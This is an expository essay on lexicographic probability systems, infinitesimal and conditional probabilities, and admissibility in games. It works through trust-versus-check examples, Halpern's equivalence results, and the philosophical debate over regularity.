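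Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, built a theory of choice on these probabilities. They wanted an agent with two properties that Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee. The agent should never choose a *weakly dominated* action, meaning one for which some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. It should also have a usable belief after any event, even one it gave probability zero. A Bayesian agent can get both properties by giving every possibility a positive probability. They thought this too restrictive for game theory, because in many equilibria each player is certain of what the other will do.

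### A list of distributions

A *lexicographic probability system* (LPS) is a finite ordered list of probability distributions $(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ over the same set of possibilities. The agent uses a single utility function $u$ and calculates the expected utility of an action once for each distribution, so an action's value is a list of $K$ numbers. It then compares actions the way a dictionary orders words. It weakly prefers action $x$ to action $y$ if

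$$\Big(\sum_{\theta}p_k(\theta)\,u(x,\theta)\Big)_{k=1}^{K}\;\ge_L\;\Big(\sum_{\theta}p_k(\theta)\,u(y,\theta)\Big)_{k=1}^{K},$$

where $\theta$ runs over the possibilities and $\ge_L$ means that the first entry that differs is larger on the left, or that no entry differs.

Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die. The first level of the belief gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. One bet pays $v$ dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The bettor takes the first bet if $v$ is 1.01 and the second if $v$ is 0.99. If $v$ is exactly 1, the bets tie on the faces and the bettor takes the second because it also pays on the edges, so no value of $v$ makes the bettor indifferent.

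The die also has eight corners, which appear at neither level, so the bettor ignores them completely. Adding a third level that gives each corner probability 1/8 would include them. An LPS has full support on a set if every member of the set has positive probability at some level. No single level has to have full support, and the list never needs more levels than there are possibilities.

### Trusting or checking

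The same rule applies to an agent that can trust a counterpart at once or check it first, at a cost of $k$:

| | Friendly counterpart | Hostile counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1 | −10 |
| Check first | 1 − k | −k |

The agent's first level gives probability 1 to "friendly" and its second level gives probability 1 to "hostile". The list of levels has full support on these two types because each type has positive probability at some level. Trusting is worth (1, −10) and checking is worth (1 − k, −k), where each pair lists the values at the first and second levels.

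If checking has no penalty, the first entries tie at 1, the second entries are −10 for trusting and 0 for checking, and the agent checks. If checking has a penalty of 0.01, the first entries are 1 for trusting and 0.99 for checking, so the agent trusts without comparing the second entries. It would still trust if a hostile counterpart could make it lose 10 million instead of 10.

An agent that gives hostility an ordinary probability $p$ behaves differently. Trusting is worth $(1-p)-10p$, or $1-11p$, and checking is worth $1-p-k$. Checking is therefore better when $p$ exceeds $k/10$, which is 0.001 when $k$ is 0.01. If the loss is $L$ instead of 10, the threshold is $k/L$, so the agent checks at lower probabilities of hostility when the loss is larger. The table compares the LPS agent with an ordinary agent whose probability of hostility is one in a million.

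| Cost of checking | Loss from trusting a hostile type | LPS agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | checks | checks |
| 0.01 | 10 | trusts | trusts |
| 0.01 | 10 million | trusts | checks |

Later levels therefore only break exact ties. These are common in game theory, where payoffs are round numbers and a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. Ties should be rare for an agent that estimates its payoffs from data, since any check takes some time or computation. For such an agent, moving a dangerous type to the second level has nearly the same effect on its choices as deleting the type, at least until something surprising happens.

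To make an agent careful about rare disasters, a designer would have to apply the lexicographic ordering to the agent's outcomes, not to its beliefs as an LPS does. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe an investor, taken from the economist John Chipman, who first minimises the probability of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth among the options that tie. If the agent in our example treated the loss of 10 as ruin and gave hostility any positive probability, it would pay any price short of ruin for the check. An agent whose LPS treats hostility as infinitely unlikely would refuse to pay even a cent for it.

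### How small a probability would do the same job

An LPS can also describe what an ordinary agent does as a probability shrinks towards zero. In the example, an ordinary agent can mix the two levels by putting weight $1-r$ on "friendly" and weight $r$ on "hostile". If checking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01, the agent checks when $r$ is above 0.001 and trusts when $r$ is below it. If checking doesn't lower the payoff, the agent checks for every positive $r$. In both cases, the agent makes the same choice as an agent with the LPS once $r$ is small enough.

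Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, states the general result. With more levels, the mixture is nested:

$$(1-r_1)\,p_1+r_1\big[(1-r_2)\,p_2+r_2[\dots]\big].$$

If one option is optimal under the LPS and another isn't, the optimal one does better once the weights $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are all small enough. How small they must be depends on the two options. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) show in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* that when the set of options is finite, a single choice of weights can reproduce every strict preference.

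So a designer who knows every action and payoff in advance can replace the list with a single ordinary distribution. For the first two rows of the table, any probability of hostility between zero and 0.001 works. For the third row, the probability must be below a billionth. A designer who later gives the agent a new action, or lets it handle larger sums, may have to choose the number again, whereas the LPS stays the same. The replacement matches the LPS only for choices made before new evidence arrives, because an ordinary agent can update from a tiny probability to a large one.

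### The axiom that gives way

Expected utility theory starts from axioms about preferences and derives probabilities and utilities from them. An LPS violates one of these, the *Archimedean axiom*. If an agent prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, the axiom requires that some lottery between $x$ and $z$ be better than $y$, and that another be worse. Put loosely, even a slight advantage is worth a small enough risk of something worse. In their overview, Blume and colleagues trace the idea to an old theme in economics, that enough of one thing can always compensate a person for giving up a little of another. They also report a suspicion that economists adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

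To see the violation, give the agent a third option, walking away, which earns 0 from either type. Its ranking is then:

- a free check, worth (1, 0);
- trusting, worth (1, −10);
- walking away, worth (0, 0).

A lottery that gives the agent a free check with probability 0.999999 and otherwise makes it walk away is worth (0.999999, 0). The first entry is less than 1, so the agent prefers to trust. The same is true for every probability below 1, so no lottery between the best and worst options is better than the middle option, trusting.

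Blume and colleagues keep the axioms that the agent can rank all its options consistently, that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't reverse their order, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. They require the Archimedean property only within a single state, so an agent that knew its counterpart to be hostile would trade the loss of 10 against the cost of checking in the usual way. They also extend to every state the axiom that the agent ranks outcomes the same way from one state to another. The agent must then care what happens in every state, which gives the list full support. An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some utility function and some LPS with full support describe its preferences.

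Full support also keeps the agent from choosing a weakly dominated action. Suppose $x$ is at least as good as $y$ against every type and better against one of them. Then $x$ does at least as well as $y$ at every level and strictly better at the first level where that type has positive probability, so the agent prefers $x$. For example, a Bayesian agent that is certain its counterpart is friendly is indifferent between trusting it and checking it when the check has no downside, while the LPS agent always checks.

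An agent's preferences determine the first level uniquely, but not the later ones. In general, mixing some of an earlier level into a later one doesn't change what the agent does before it learns more. In the example, replacing the second level with a fifty-fifty mixture of "friendly" and "hostile" makes trusting worth (1, −4.5) and a free check worth (1, 0.5), but the agent's choice between trusting and checking stays the same at any price for the check. So with two types, the probability of one half at the second level has no meaning of its own.

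Levels that overlap in this way can also express a very slight leaning toward one state. In an example from Halpern (2018), *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, two states are equally likely at the first level, and the second level puts all the probability on state 1. The agent prefers a prize in state 1 to the same prize in state 2, but if the prize in state 2 is larger by any amount, it prefers that one.

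### What an LPS does with evidence

When an agent with an LPS observes an event $E$, it drops every level that gave $E$ probability zero. It updates each remaining level by Bayes' rule and keeps them in their old order:

$$(p_1,\dots,p_K)\,\big|\,E=\big(p_{k_1}(\cdot\mid E),\,p_{k_2}(\cdot\mid E),\dots\big),$$

where $k_1<k_2<\dots$ are the levels that gave $E$ a positive probability. If the list has full support, at least one level survives any event, so the agent never has to divide zero by zero.

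To apply the rule to types, each level has to cover what the types do as well as which type the counterpart is. Suppose the counterpart delivers goods and holds the agent's confidential data. Besides the friendly and the hostile type there is now a careless one:

| Type | Place in the LPS | Chance that a delivery is late | Chance of a leak in a given month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | first level, probability 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
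| Careless | second level, probability 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | second level, probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose three deliveries in a row come late. The first level gave this a probability of 0.001, which is above zero, so the agent keeps that level, and it still assigns probability 1 to "friendly". The agent also keeps the second level but updates its probabilities. The weight on "careless" becomes 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.0243 and the weight on "hostile" becomes 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.0729, so within that level the hostile type is now three times as likely as the careless one. The agent still trusts its counterpart whenever checking has any downside.

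More late deliveries don't raise the hostile type's first-level probability above zero. Twenty in a row have a probability of $10^{-20}$ if the counterpart is friendly and about 0.12 if it is hostile, but the agent keeps its first level because $10^{-20}$ is positive. An ordinary agent that started with one in a million on "hostile" and the rest on "friendly" would have thought hostility more likely than not after seven late deliveries. If each observation in a finite run has positive probability at the first level given the earlier ones, the whole run does too, so it can't promote a type from the second level, however long it is.

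The first level gave a leak probability zero, so after a single leak the agent drops that level and uses the second. The second level had already been updated on three late deliveries, although they hadn't changed the agent's choices, and it put the odds of "hostile" against "careless" at 3 to 1. A leak is 20 times as probable from a hostile counterpart, so (if leaks and late deliveries are independent for a given type) the odds rise to 60 to 1 and the probability of hostility to 0.98. Without the late deliveries, that probability would be 0.69.

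Halpern describes this as a sequence of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent discards a hypothesis only when it sees something that had probability zero under that hypothesis. This interpretation fits best when no possibility appears at more than one level. In that case, Blume and colleagues treat the second level as the posterior the agent would hold if it learned that the first was wrong.

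The promotion is abrupt, and the agent can't undo it. "Friendly" appears at no remaining level, so if the report of the leak was false, later evidence can't bring the friendly type back. One fix is to put "friendly, with a false report" at the second level, next to the careless and hostile types. A first report then promotes all three explanations together, and Bayes' rule can weigh them against each other. Allowing for false reports at the first level works less well. If a false report has a probability of, say, one in a million there, a reported leak no longer has probability zero at that level, and the agent explains it as a false report. It explains even a tenth report this way, although ten such errors have a probability of only $10^{-60}$.

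An event can promote the second level only if the first level gave that event zero probability. If the first level gives every action of the counterpart some positive probability, as the policies of many trained systems do, no action can ever promote the second level.

A *conditional probability system* is a belief that takes conditional probabilities as basic, and it gives an agent similar fallback beliefs after a surprise. Roger Myerson proposed it in the 1980s, and Blume and colleagues point out that it doesn't exclude weakly dominated actions. In the example, such an agent would use its belief about hostile counterparts only after a leak, so until then it would be indifferent between trusting and a free check.

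In games with several moves, a player may have to choose again after each surprise. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) describes a version by Asheim and Perea (2005), which gives the player a separate LPS for each event it might observe.

### Perfect and proper equilibrium

Blume and colleagues designed these systems partly to explain two refinements of Nash equilibrium. Selten's *perfect equilibrium* (1975) keeps only the equilibria that survive when each player allows for a tiny chance that the other makes any possible mistake. Myerson's *proper equilibrium* (1978) also requires mistakes that are worse for the player making them to be far less likely than milder ones. In an LPS, a player's first level is the strategy that the counterpart really uses, and the later levels contain the counterpart's possible mistakes. Blume and colleagues prove that a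 two-player equilibrium is perfect exactly when some such beliefs with full support make both strategies optimal. It is proper exactly when some such beliefs also treat any action that is worse for the counterpart as infinitely less likely than a better one. Only the actions at the first level have to be best choices for the counterpart, so a player can expect a rational counterpart and still consider its possible mistakes. With three or more players, the beliefs must also come from a common LPS and treat the players' mistakes as independent.

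One of their games shows the difference. Two players each choose low, middle or high, and the table gives a player's payoff for its own choice (row) against the other's (column):

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players choose low, both choose middle, or both choose high. The low equilibrium isn't perfect, because middle weakly dominates low. The middle equilibrium is perfect. A player who expects middle gets 2 from either middle or high, and if its second level is "the other chooses low", middle is better because it earns 1 and high earns 0. But the middle equilibrium isn't proper, because properness requires worse mistakes to come later on the list. Against a player who chooses middle, low earns 1 and high earns 2, so low must come after high. With high at the second level,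 high earns 3 and middle earns 2, so the player switches to high. Only the high equilibrium is proper.

In this game, the beliefs are about the counterpart's actions. Kambhampati applies the same restrictions to beliefs about types, for a designer who sets the rules of a sale without knowing how much the buyers value the goods. A common approach is to pick the rules with the best worst case. This often leaves many rules tied, some of them weakly dominated, so the later levels matter for choosing among them. The first level contains only the types that are worst for the designer. The strictest version also requires full support and puts more harmful types before less harmful ones.

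For a monopolist who offers a menu of products, this strictest version selects a single menu, which is efficient. An ordinary Bayesian seller often makes the cheap product worse than it needs to be, so that buyers who value quality pay for the expensive one. The seller loses a little on low-valuation buyers but gains more on high-valuation buyers. An LPS seller places low-valuation buyers at an earlier level, so no gain on high-valuation buyers can make up for even a small loss on low-valuation ones, just as avoiding a loss to a hostile counterpart, however large, could not justify a check that cost 0.01.

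The same beliefs can also produce a bad outcome. Kambhampati considers a firm deciding whether to build a public good, where each person's valuation is high or low. When enough people have high valuations, each of them knows the firm will build anyway, so each can claim a low valuation and pay less. These cases bring in little revenue, which moves them up the firm's list. To collect more revenue in these cases, the firm builds less often when fewer people have high valuations. As the population grows and the cost per person stays the same, the firm has an appreciable chance of building only when nearly everyone values the good highly.

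## Are infinitesimal probabilities the same as lexicographic ones?

An agent can turn a two-level LPS into a single probability distribution by using infinitesimals. An *infinitesimal* is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. In 1961 the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to add such numbers to the real numbers without contradiction. A simple system of this kind adds one infinitesimal, $\epsilon$, and all the numbers obtained from it by arithmetic, such as $3\epsilon$, $\epsilon^2$ and $1/\epsilon$.

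To compare two of these numbers, we write each in rising powers of $\epsilon$ and look at the first coefficient that differs. So 5 is larger than $5-1000\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is larger than a million times $\epsilon^2$. An LPS compares lists of expected utilities in the same way. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its two levels, the single distribution is

$$p=(1-\epsilon)\,p_1+\epsilon\,p_2.$$

In the earlier example, an agent can trust a counterpart or check it first, and its LPS puts "friendly" at the first level and "hostile" at the second. With infinitesimal probabilities, trusting is worth $1-11\epsilon$, a free check is worth $1-\epsilon$, and a check that costs 0.01 is worth $0.99-\epsilon$. The agent prefers the free check to trusting and trusting to the paid check, as it did with the LPS.

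Updating needs no special rule, because no possible type has probability zero. In the data-leak example, the careless type has probability $0.9\epsilon$ and the hostile one $0.1\epsilon$. After a leak, Bayes' rule multiplies these by each type's chance of leaking, giving $0.9\epsilon\times0.01$ and $0.1\epsilon\times0.2$. The $\epsilon$ cancels when these are normalized, so the hostile type gets probability 0.02/0.029, or about 0.69, as it did with the LPS.

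### When two beliefs count as the same

Halpern calls two beliefs *equivalent* if they rank all bets the same way by expected value, where a bet assigns a real-valued payoff to each state. On a finite set of states, every LPS has an equivalent infinitesimal probability, and vice versa. In the infinitesimal version of an LPS, a third level gets the weight $\epsilon^2$, a fourth $\epsilon^3$, and so on. The choice of infinitesimal for $\epsilon$ makes no difference.

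To go from infinitesimals back to a list, one takes out the real-valued part first. Suppose state 1 has probability $1/2+\epsilon$ and state 2 has $1/2-\epsilon$. Rounding to the nearest real numbers gives the first level, (1/2, 1/2). The remainder adds $\epsilon$ to one state and subtracts it from the other, and a negative number can't be a probability, so we borrow a little from the first level:

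$$\big(\tfrac12+\epsilon,\ \tfrac12-\epsilon\big)=(1-2\epsilon)\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\big)+2\epsilon\,(1,0).$$

The second level therefore assigns probability 1 to state 1. On a finite set, this procedure ends after at most as many levels as there are states.

Blume and colleagues had already connected the two representations, but they left open whether the infinitesimal probability might have to change with the agent's utility function. Halpern proved that a single one works for all real-valued utility functions. With infinite payoffs, the choice of infinitesimal matters. If trusting a hostile counterpart would lead to a loss of $1/\epsilon$, the expected loss from trusting would be 1 if the probability of hostility were $\epsilon$, but only $\epsilon$ if it were $\epsilon^2$.

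Both representations also allow preferences to change abruptly in the limit. In one of Halpern's examples, state 1 has probability $1/3-1/n$ and state 2 has probability $1/3-\epsilon$. For every whole number $n$, the agent would rather bet on state 2. In the limit, as $n$ grows, state 1 has probability $1/3$ and the agent would rather bet on state 1. Proofs that a Nash equilibrium exists rely on continuity, but Halpern knows of no such proof that this kind of jump would break.

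### What conditional probabilities leave out

A conditional probability system also keeps beliefs ready for surprises, but it uses only real numbers. It assigns a distribution $P(\cdot\mid E)$ to every event $E$ that the agent might learn, and requires these distributions to fit together. If $A$ lies inside $B$ and $B$ inside $C$, then

$$P(A\mid C)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B\mid C).$$

For the friendly, careless and hostile types above, $P(\text{friendly}\mid\text{any type})=1$ and $P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{not friendly})=0.1$. Philosophers usually work with a version called a *Popper function*. In Halpern's definition, an agent that can condition on an event can also condition on any event that contains it.

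On a finite set, one can convert a Popper function into an LPS step by step. The first level covers the smallest set of states that has probability 1. The second covers the smallest set that has probability 1 given that the first set is ruled out, and so on. The levels of the resulting LPS never overlap, and every LPS without overlaps comes from exactly one Popper function. Conditional probabilities cannot represent an LPS with overlapping levels.

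The two-state belief above, which Halpern describes as making state 1 "very slightly more likely", is one of them, since state 1 appears at both levels. Because of the $\epsilon$, an agent choosing between equal prizes prefers the one in state 1, but it prefers any larger prize in state 2.

No conditional probability system can reproduce both preferences. With two states, the only events to condition on are state 1, state 2, and either of them. Conditioning on a single state gives that state probability 1, so the system is determined by one real number, $q=P(\text{state 1}\mid\text{either})$. If $q$ is 1/2, the agent is indifferent between the two equal prizes. If $q$ is above 1/2, the agent also prefers the prize in state 1 to some slightly larger prizes in state 2. With $q=0.51$, for example, it prefers a prize of 1 in state 1 to any prize below about 1.04 in state 2.

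The comparison changes if we also consider what the agent prefers after each piece of evidence. Halpern credits Asheim and Perea with observing that conditional probability systems can then express some patterns of preference that the other two representations can't. For example, an agent might be indifferent to a free check until it learns that the counterpart is hostile. An LPS that covers the hostile type can't express this, because an agent with that LPS prefers the free check from the start.

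The match also depends on which events the agent may condition on. In another of Halpern's examples there are four types, A to D, and the agent has beliefs only for reports that narrow them down to a pair. It would think A and B equally likely, C and D equally likely, C twice as likely as A, and B twice as likely as D. Each of these beliefs is fine alone, but together they make A four times as likely as itself, so no LPS produces them. This can't happen when the agent is a player who gets its evidence by moving through a game and forgets nothing, because later evidence only subdivides the possibilities that earlier evidence left open.

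### Several unlikely types at once

Suppose an agent deals with two counterparts, thinks each is hostile with probability $\epsilon$, and regards their types as independent. It multiplies as usual:

| | Second friendly | Second hostile |
|---|---|---|
| First friendly | $(1-\epsilon)^2$ | $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ |
| First hostile | $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ | $\epsilon^2$ |

The equivalent LPS has three levels. Both counterparts are friendly at the first, exactly one is hostile at the second (with probability 1/2 for each), and both are hostile at the third. This LPS is harder to derive directly from the counterparts' own lists, which each have two levels, "friendly" and then "hostile". Multiplying those lists level by level gives "both friendly" followed by "both hostile", which leaves out the case where only one is hostile. Blume and colleagues therefore define types as independent under an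 LPS if they are independent in the ordinary sense under some equivalent infinitesimal probability.

The definition needs the word "some" because the types can be independent under one belief but not under an equivalent one. Halpern compares the belief in the table with one that keeps each counterpart's probability of hostility at $\epsilon$ but gives "both hostile" the probability $\epsilon^3$. Under this belief, learning that one counterpart is hostile lowers the probability that the other is hostile from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon^2$, so the types aren't independent. Yet the two beliefs rank every real-valued bet the same way and correspond to the same three-level list.

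Correlation could affect decisions if both counterparts might belong to the same hostile owner. The agent should then put "both hostile" at the second level, alongside the two cases in which only one is hostile. If each case has probability 1/3 within that level, discovering that one counterpart is hostile raises the probability that the other is hostile from an infinitesimal to 1/2.

Halpern's looser notion, *approximate independence*, ignores infinitesimal changes in probability, and it holds under one belief whenever it holds under an equivalent one. However, it isn't symmetric. In the table, learning that the first counterpart is hostile raises the probability of "both hostile" from $\epsilon^2$ to $\epsilon$, which doesn't count as a change, but learning that both are hostile raises the probability of "first hostile" from $\epsilon$ to 1, which does.

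Checking types one at a time can also miss a dependence that shows up after a surprise. Suppose the first counterpart is almost certainly friendly but may be careless or hostile, each with probability about $\epsilon$, and the second is hostile with about the same probability. The probability that the first is careless and the second hostile is $\epsilon^2$, and the probability that both are hostile is $2\epsilon^2$. Before any surprise, learning the second counterpart's type changes the probability of each of the first's types only by an infinitesimal. But once the agent knows that the first counterpart isn't friendly, learning that the second is hostile raises the probability that the first is hostile from 1/2 to 2/3. Halpern therefore requires approximate independence to hold within every narrower set of types as well.

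### Infinite sets of types

Even a game with two players and two moves each has infinitely many possible types, because a type includes a belief and a belief can put any probability from 0 to 1 on the other player's moves. Results that hold only on finite sets therefore don't apply to type spaces that include every possible belief, such as the universal type space.

On infinite sets, every LPS still has an equivalent infinitesimal probability, but some infinitesimal probabilities have no equivalent LPS. Halpern's example is a whole number picked at random, with all numbers equally likely. The numbers can stand for infinitely many types. An agent can give each type probability $\epsilon$, so that any set of $n$ types has probability $n\epsilon$ and the remaining types together have probability $1-n\epsilon$. It then prefers a bet on three types to a bet on two, and a bet on one type to nothing.

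No LPS ranks these bets the same way. The agent is indifferent between bets on any two types, so each level of the list must give every type the same probability. Infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1, so the probability must be zero at every level, which would make a bet on any single type worth nothing.

A Popper function does better here because, given any finite set of types, it can make every type in that set equally likely. This is another case where a Popper function matches no LPS. Alfréd Rényi's framework from the 1950s avoids the problem by letting a level be a count of types, with an infinite total, instead of a probability distribution.

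Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that Popper functions and lists do match on infinite sets if both are *countably additive*, meaning that the probabilities of separate events in an infinite sequence add up to the probability that one of them occurs. The random number example violates this condition, since each number has a real-valued probability of zero but some number is certain to come up. The lists must also be *structured*, with each level concentrated on a set to which all earlier levels assign probability zero.

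Even with countable additivity, infinitesimal probabilities and lists are not equivalent. Halpern gives a sequence of states with probabilities $1/2+\epsilon$, $1/4-\epsilon$, $1/8+\epsilon/2$, $1/16-\epsilon/2$ and so on, where the real parts shrink faster than the infinitesimal corrections. In the two-state example we could absorb the negative correction by borrowing $2\epsilon$ from the first level. Here the second state requires borrowing $4\epsilon$, the fourth $8\epsilon$ and the sixth $16\epsilon$, so no finite multiple of $\epsilon$ is enough for all of them. Halpern proves that no other list works either.

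Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, describe a closer relation. They call the three representations a "virtuous triangle" because one can get from any of them to the others. They prove that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to some infinitesimal probability of a particular kind, and vice versa. But infinitesimal closeness ignores the difference between $1/2+\epsilon$ and $1/2$, which can decide a choice between bets with equal prizes. They also show that the values of their infinitesimal probabilities can be put in lexicographic order. But the random number example shows that such an order can't always come from a list of ordinary probability distributions that ranks the bets correctly.

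### Must every possible event have a positive probability?

In philosophy, *regularity* is the rule that every possible event must have positive probability. An agent with a finite list of types can follow this rule with ordinary real numbers. An agent needs something like infinitesimals to follow it on an uncountable set or for a fair lottery over all whole numbers.

In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) defend infinitesimal probabilities with three problems that arise in a fair lottery on the whole numbers if every ticket has probability zero. The probability that ticket 1 won, given that 1, 2 or 3 did, is zero divided by zero, although it should clearly be 1/3. A ticket is worth nothing, however large the prize. Somebody who holds the winning ticket can't use Bayes' rule to come to believe that it won.

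*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) introduced a theory that builds probabilities from finite samples. Ticket 7 has a share of $1/n$ in any sample of $n$ tickets that includes it. This share shrinks as the samples grow but never reaches zero, and the theory treats the whole pattern of shares as a new, infinitely small number. To compare two patterns that differ on some samples, it uses an *ultrafilter*, a rule that fixes which collections of samples settle the comparison.

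Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals can't describe an endless series of fair coin tosses. Let $x$ be the probability that every toss lands heads and $y$ the probability that every toss from the second onward lands heads. The first toss is fair and independent of the rest, so $x=y/2$. But the series that starts at the second toss is physically like the full one, so $x=y$. Both equations hold only if $x$ is zero.

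Benci and colleagues accept the first equation and reject the second. Within one model, "heads from the second toss onward" is a larger event than heads on every toss, because it also includes the series that begins with tails. In another model, which starts counting at the second toss, the shorter series would get the value $x$. In their view, Williamson's argument equates probabilities from two different models. This removes the contradiction, but an agent that uses a single model must then give different probabilities to two series that look exactly alike.

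Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, deny that this is a drawback. They argue that a series with one toss for every whole number is a mathematical model of a very large number of tosses, and that nothing physical forces us to choose it. We could instead use an infinite whole number $H$ of tosses, which Robinson's system allows. Leaving out the first toss then leaves $H-1$, so the two series have different lengths and the supposed symmetry disappears. This answer works for physical processes idealised as infinite, but not for Williamson's case, a series that really has one toss for every ordinary whole number.

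Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, questions whether the new numbers are needed. He calls it the "numerical fallacy" to assume that a model can represent a distinction only with different numbers. A probability model also contains a set of possibilities, so it can mark an event as possible by including it in that set, even if its probability is zero. Conditional probabilities, such as the 1/3 in the lottery, can represent further distinctions. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, replies with a counterexample to several proposals of this kind, including Easwaran's. According to Thong, these proposals rank possible events above impossible ones but still give wrong results. The two-state example above also suggests that such proposals are inadequate, since it contains a preference that no set of conditional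 probabilities can express.

Alan Hájek pointed out that whatever number system one picks for probabilities, some set of possibilities is too large for all its members to have positive values. Benci and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the set of possibilities first and then constructing a number system large enough for it. The drawback is that no single scale covers the probabilities of every lottery.

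Alexander Pruss based another objection on this lack of a common scale. Suppose each ticket in the lottery on the whole numbers has probability $\epsilon$, and a second lottery has tickets 1 to $M$, where $M$ is an infinite whole number much smaller than $1/\epsilon$. The second lottery contains every ticket in the first and many more, yet each of its tickets seems to have the higher probability $1/M$. Benci and colleagues reply that $1/M$ comes from a different theory of infinitesimal probability. Applied to both lotteries, their method gives each ticket in the larger one a lower probability than a ticket in the first.

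The hardest objection to answer is that infinitesimal probabilities are arbitrary. *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities* (Pruss, 2018) traces this objection to Hájek and Easwaran, who argued that nobody can specify a particular system of infinitesimals to use. Pruss also claims that one can rescale the infinitesimal part of a probability without changing any decision. Bottazzi and Katz answer that Robinson's rules of reasoning do not apply to the rescaled functions. Benci and colleagues concede that many ultrafilters serve equally well, but point out that ordinary probability theory involves a similar choice about which events get a probability.

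For an agent with finitely many types and real-valued payoffs, Halpern's result implies that the choice of infinitesimal doesn't matter, since $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^2$ lead to the same decisions. On infinite sets, the choice can matter a great deal. Benci and colleagues cite a set of whole numbers, constructed by Philip Kremer, whose probability in the fair lottery can be close to any fraction between 0 and 1, depending on the ultrafilter. Two agents that both regard the lottery as fair could then disagree about whether to bet on that set at even odds, and no evidence about the lottery's fairness would settle which is right.

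## Can an agent rule nothing out and still expect others to be rational?

A cautious agent avoids weakly dominated strategies, and game theorists call the remaining strategies *admissible*. A strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best choice under some ordinary distribution with full support, meaning one that gives every strategy of the counterpart a positive probability. Caution in this sense therefore means ruling out none of the counterpart's strategies. But an agent that is certain its counterpart is rational seems bound to give probability zero to the strategies that no rational counterpart would play.

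The economist Larry Samuelson drew attention to this conflict in 1992. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, illustrate it with a game in which Ann chooses U or D and Bob chooses L or R. Ann does better with U against L and better with D against R. Bob does equally well with L and R if Ann plays U, but better with L if she plays D. Only this pattern matters for the argument, and the following payoffs (Ann's first) are a simple way to produce it:

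| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Bob gives both of Ann's strategies positive probability, he plays L, because L is never worse than R and is better against D. Ann can work this out, so if she is certain that Bob is rational, she gives R probability zero, and her belief no longer has full support on {L, R}.

A small positive probability for R is not a safe compromise either, because Ann would still choose D if its payoff against R were large enough, even though she hardly expects Bob to make the mistake of playing R.

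Samuelson's own approach was to have each player include every strategy that could be optimal for the other and exclude the rest. *Supplement to “Admissibility in Games”* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) shows that no solution meets this requirement in this game. Suppose Ann plays only U. Both of Bob's strategies are optimal against U, so Ann must include both. But D can then be optimal for her, so Bob must include D, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that Ann might play D. Then Bob plays L, Ann responds with U, and D is excluded again.

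### Including and excluding the same strategy

A lexicographic probability system, the ordered list of distributions described earlier, lets Ann do both. Her first level gives probability 1 to L and her second gives probability 1 to R. U is then worth (1, 0) and D (0, 1), so she plays U. Her belief has full support on {L, R} because each strategy has positive probability at some level. She also considers L, the only rational choice for a cautious Bob, infinitely more likely than R. If Bob's list puts U first and D second, L is worth (1, 1) to him and R (1, 0), so he plays L.

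Ann doesn't *believe* that Bob is rational in the usual sense of the word. For that, she would have to be indifferent to anything that might happen if he were irrational, whereas she would rather have chosen D if he plays R. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion. Ann *assumes* an event if she considers it infinitely more likely than its negation but doesn't exclude the negation. On a finite set, a full-support list $(\mu_0,\dots,\mu_{n-1})$ with no overlap between its levels assumes an event $E$ if there is a level $j$ such that

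$$\mu_i(E)=1\ \text{ for all } i\le j,\qquad \mu_i(E)=0\ \text{ for all } i>j.$$

This means that whenever Ann would prefer one option to another supposing $E$ is true, she also prefers it without that supposition.

Unlike ordinary belief, assumption doesn't carry over from an event to a wider one. The earlier agent, whose first level is "friendly" and whose second level gives 0.9 to "careless" and 0.1 to "hostile", assumes that its counterpart is friendly but not that it is friendly or careless, because the second level gives that wider event a probability of 0.9, which is neither 1 nor 0. Its choices between two bets show why. One pays 1 if the counterpart is careless, and the other pays 100 if it is hostile. If the agent supposes that the counterpart is friendly or careless, it prefers the first bet. Without that supposition, the bets tie at the first level and are worth 0.9 and 10 at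 the second, so it prefers the second bet.

If Bob has infinitely many types, the definition needs a further condition. In an example from the supplement, Bob's types form a continuum, and exactly one of them can rationally play a strategy called C. Ann's first level spreads its probability evenly over all the types playing L, and her second spreads its probability evenly over all the types playing C or R. Any single type then has probability zero at both levels, so Ann has ruled out the case in which Bob is rational and plays C, even though the formula above holds for "Bob is rational". To prevent this, Brandenburger and colleagues also require every *part* of the assumed event to have positive probability at some level. A part is any non-empty overlap between the event and an open set. An open set is roughly a set that contains everything sufficiently close to each of its members.

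### What a rational player must leave open

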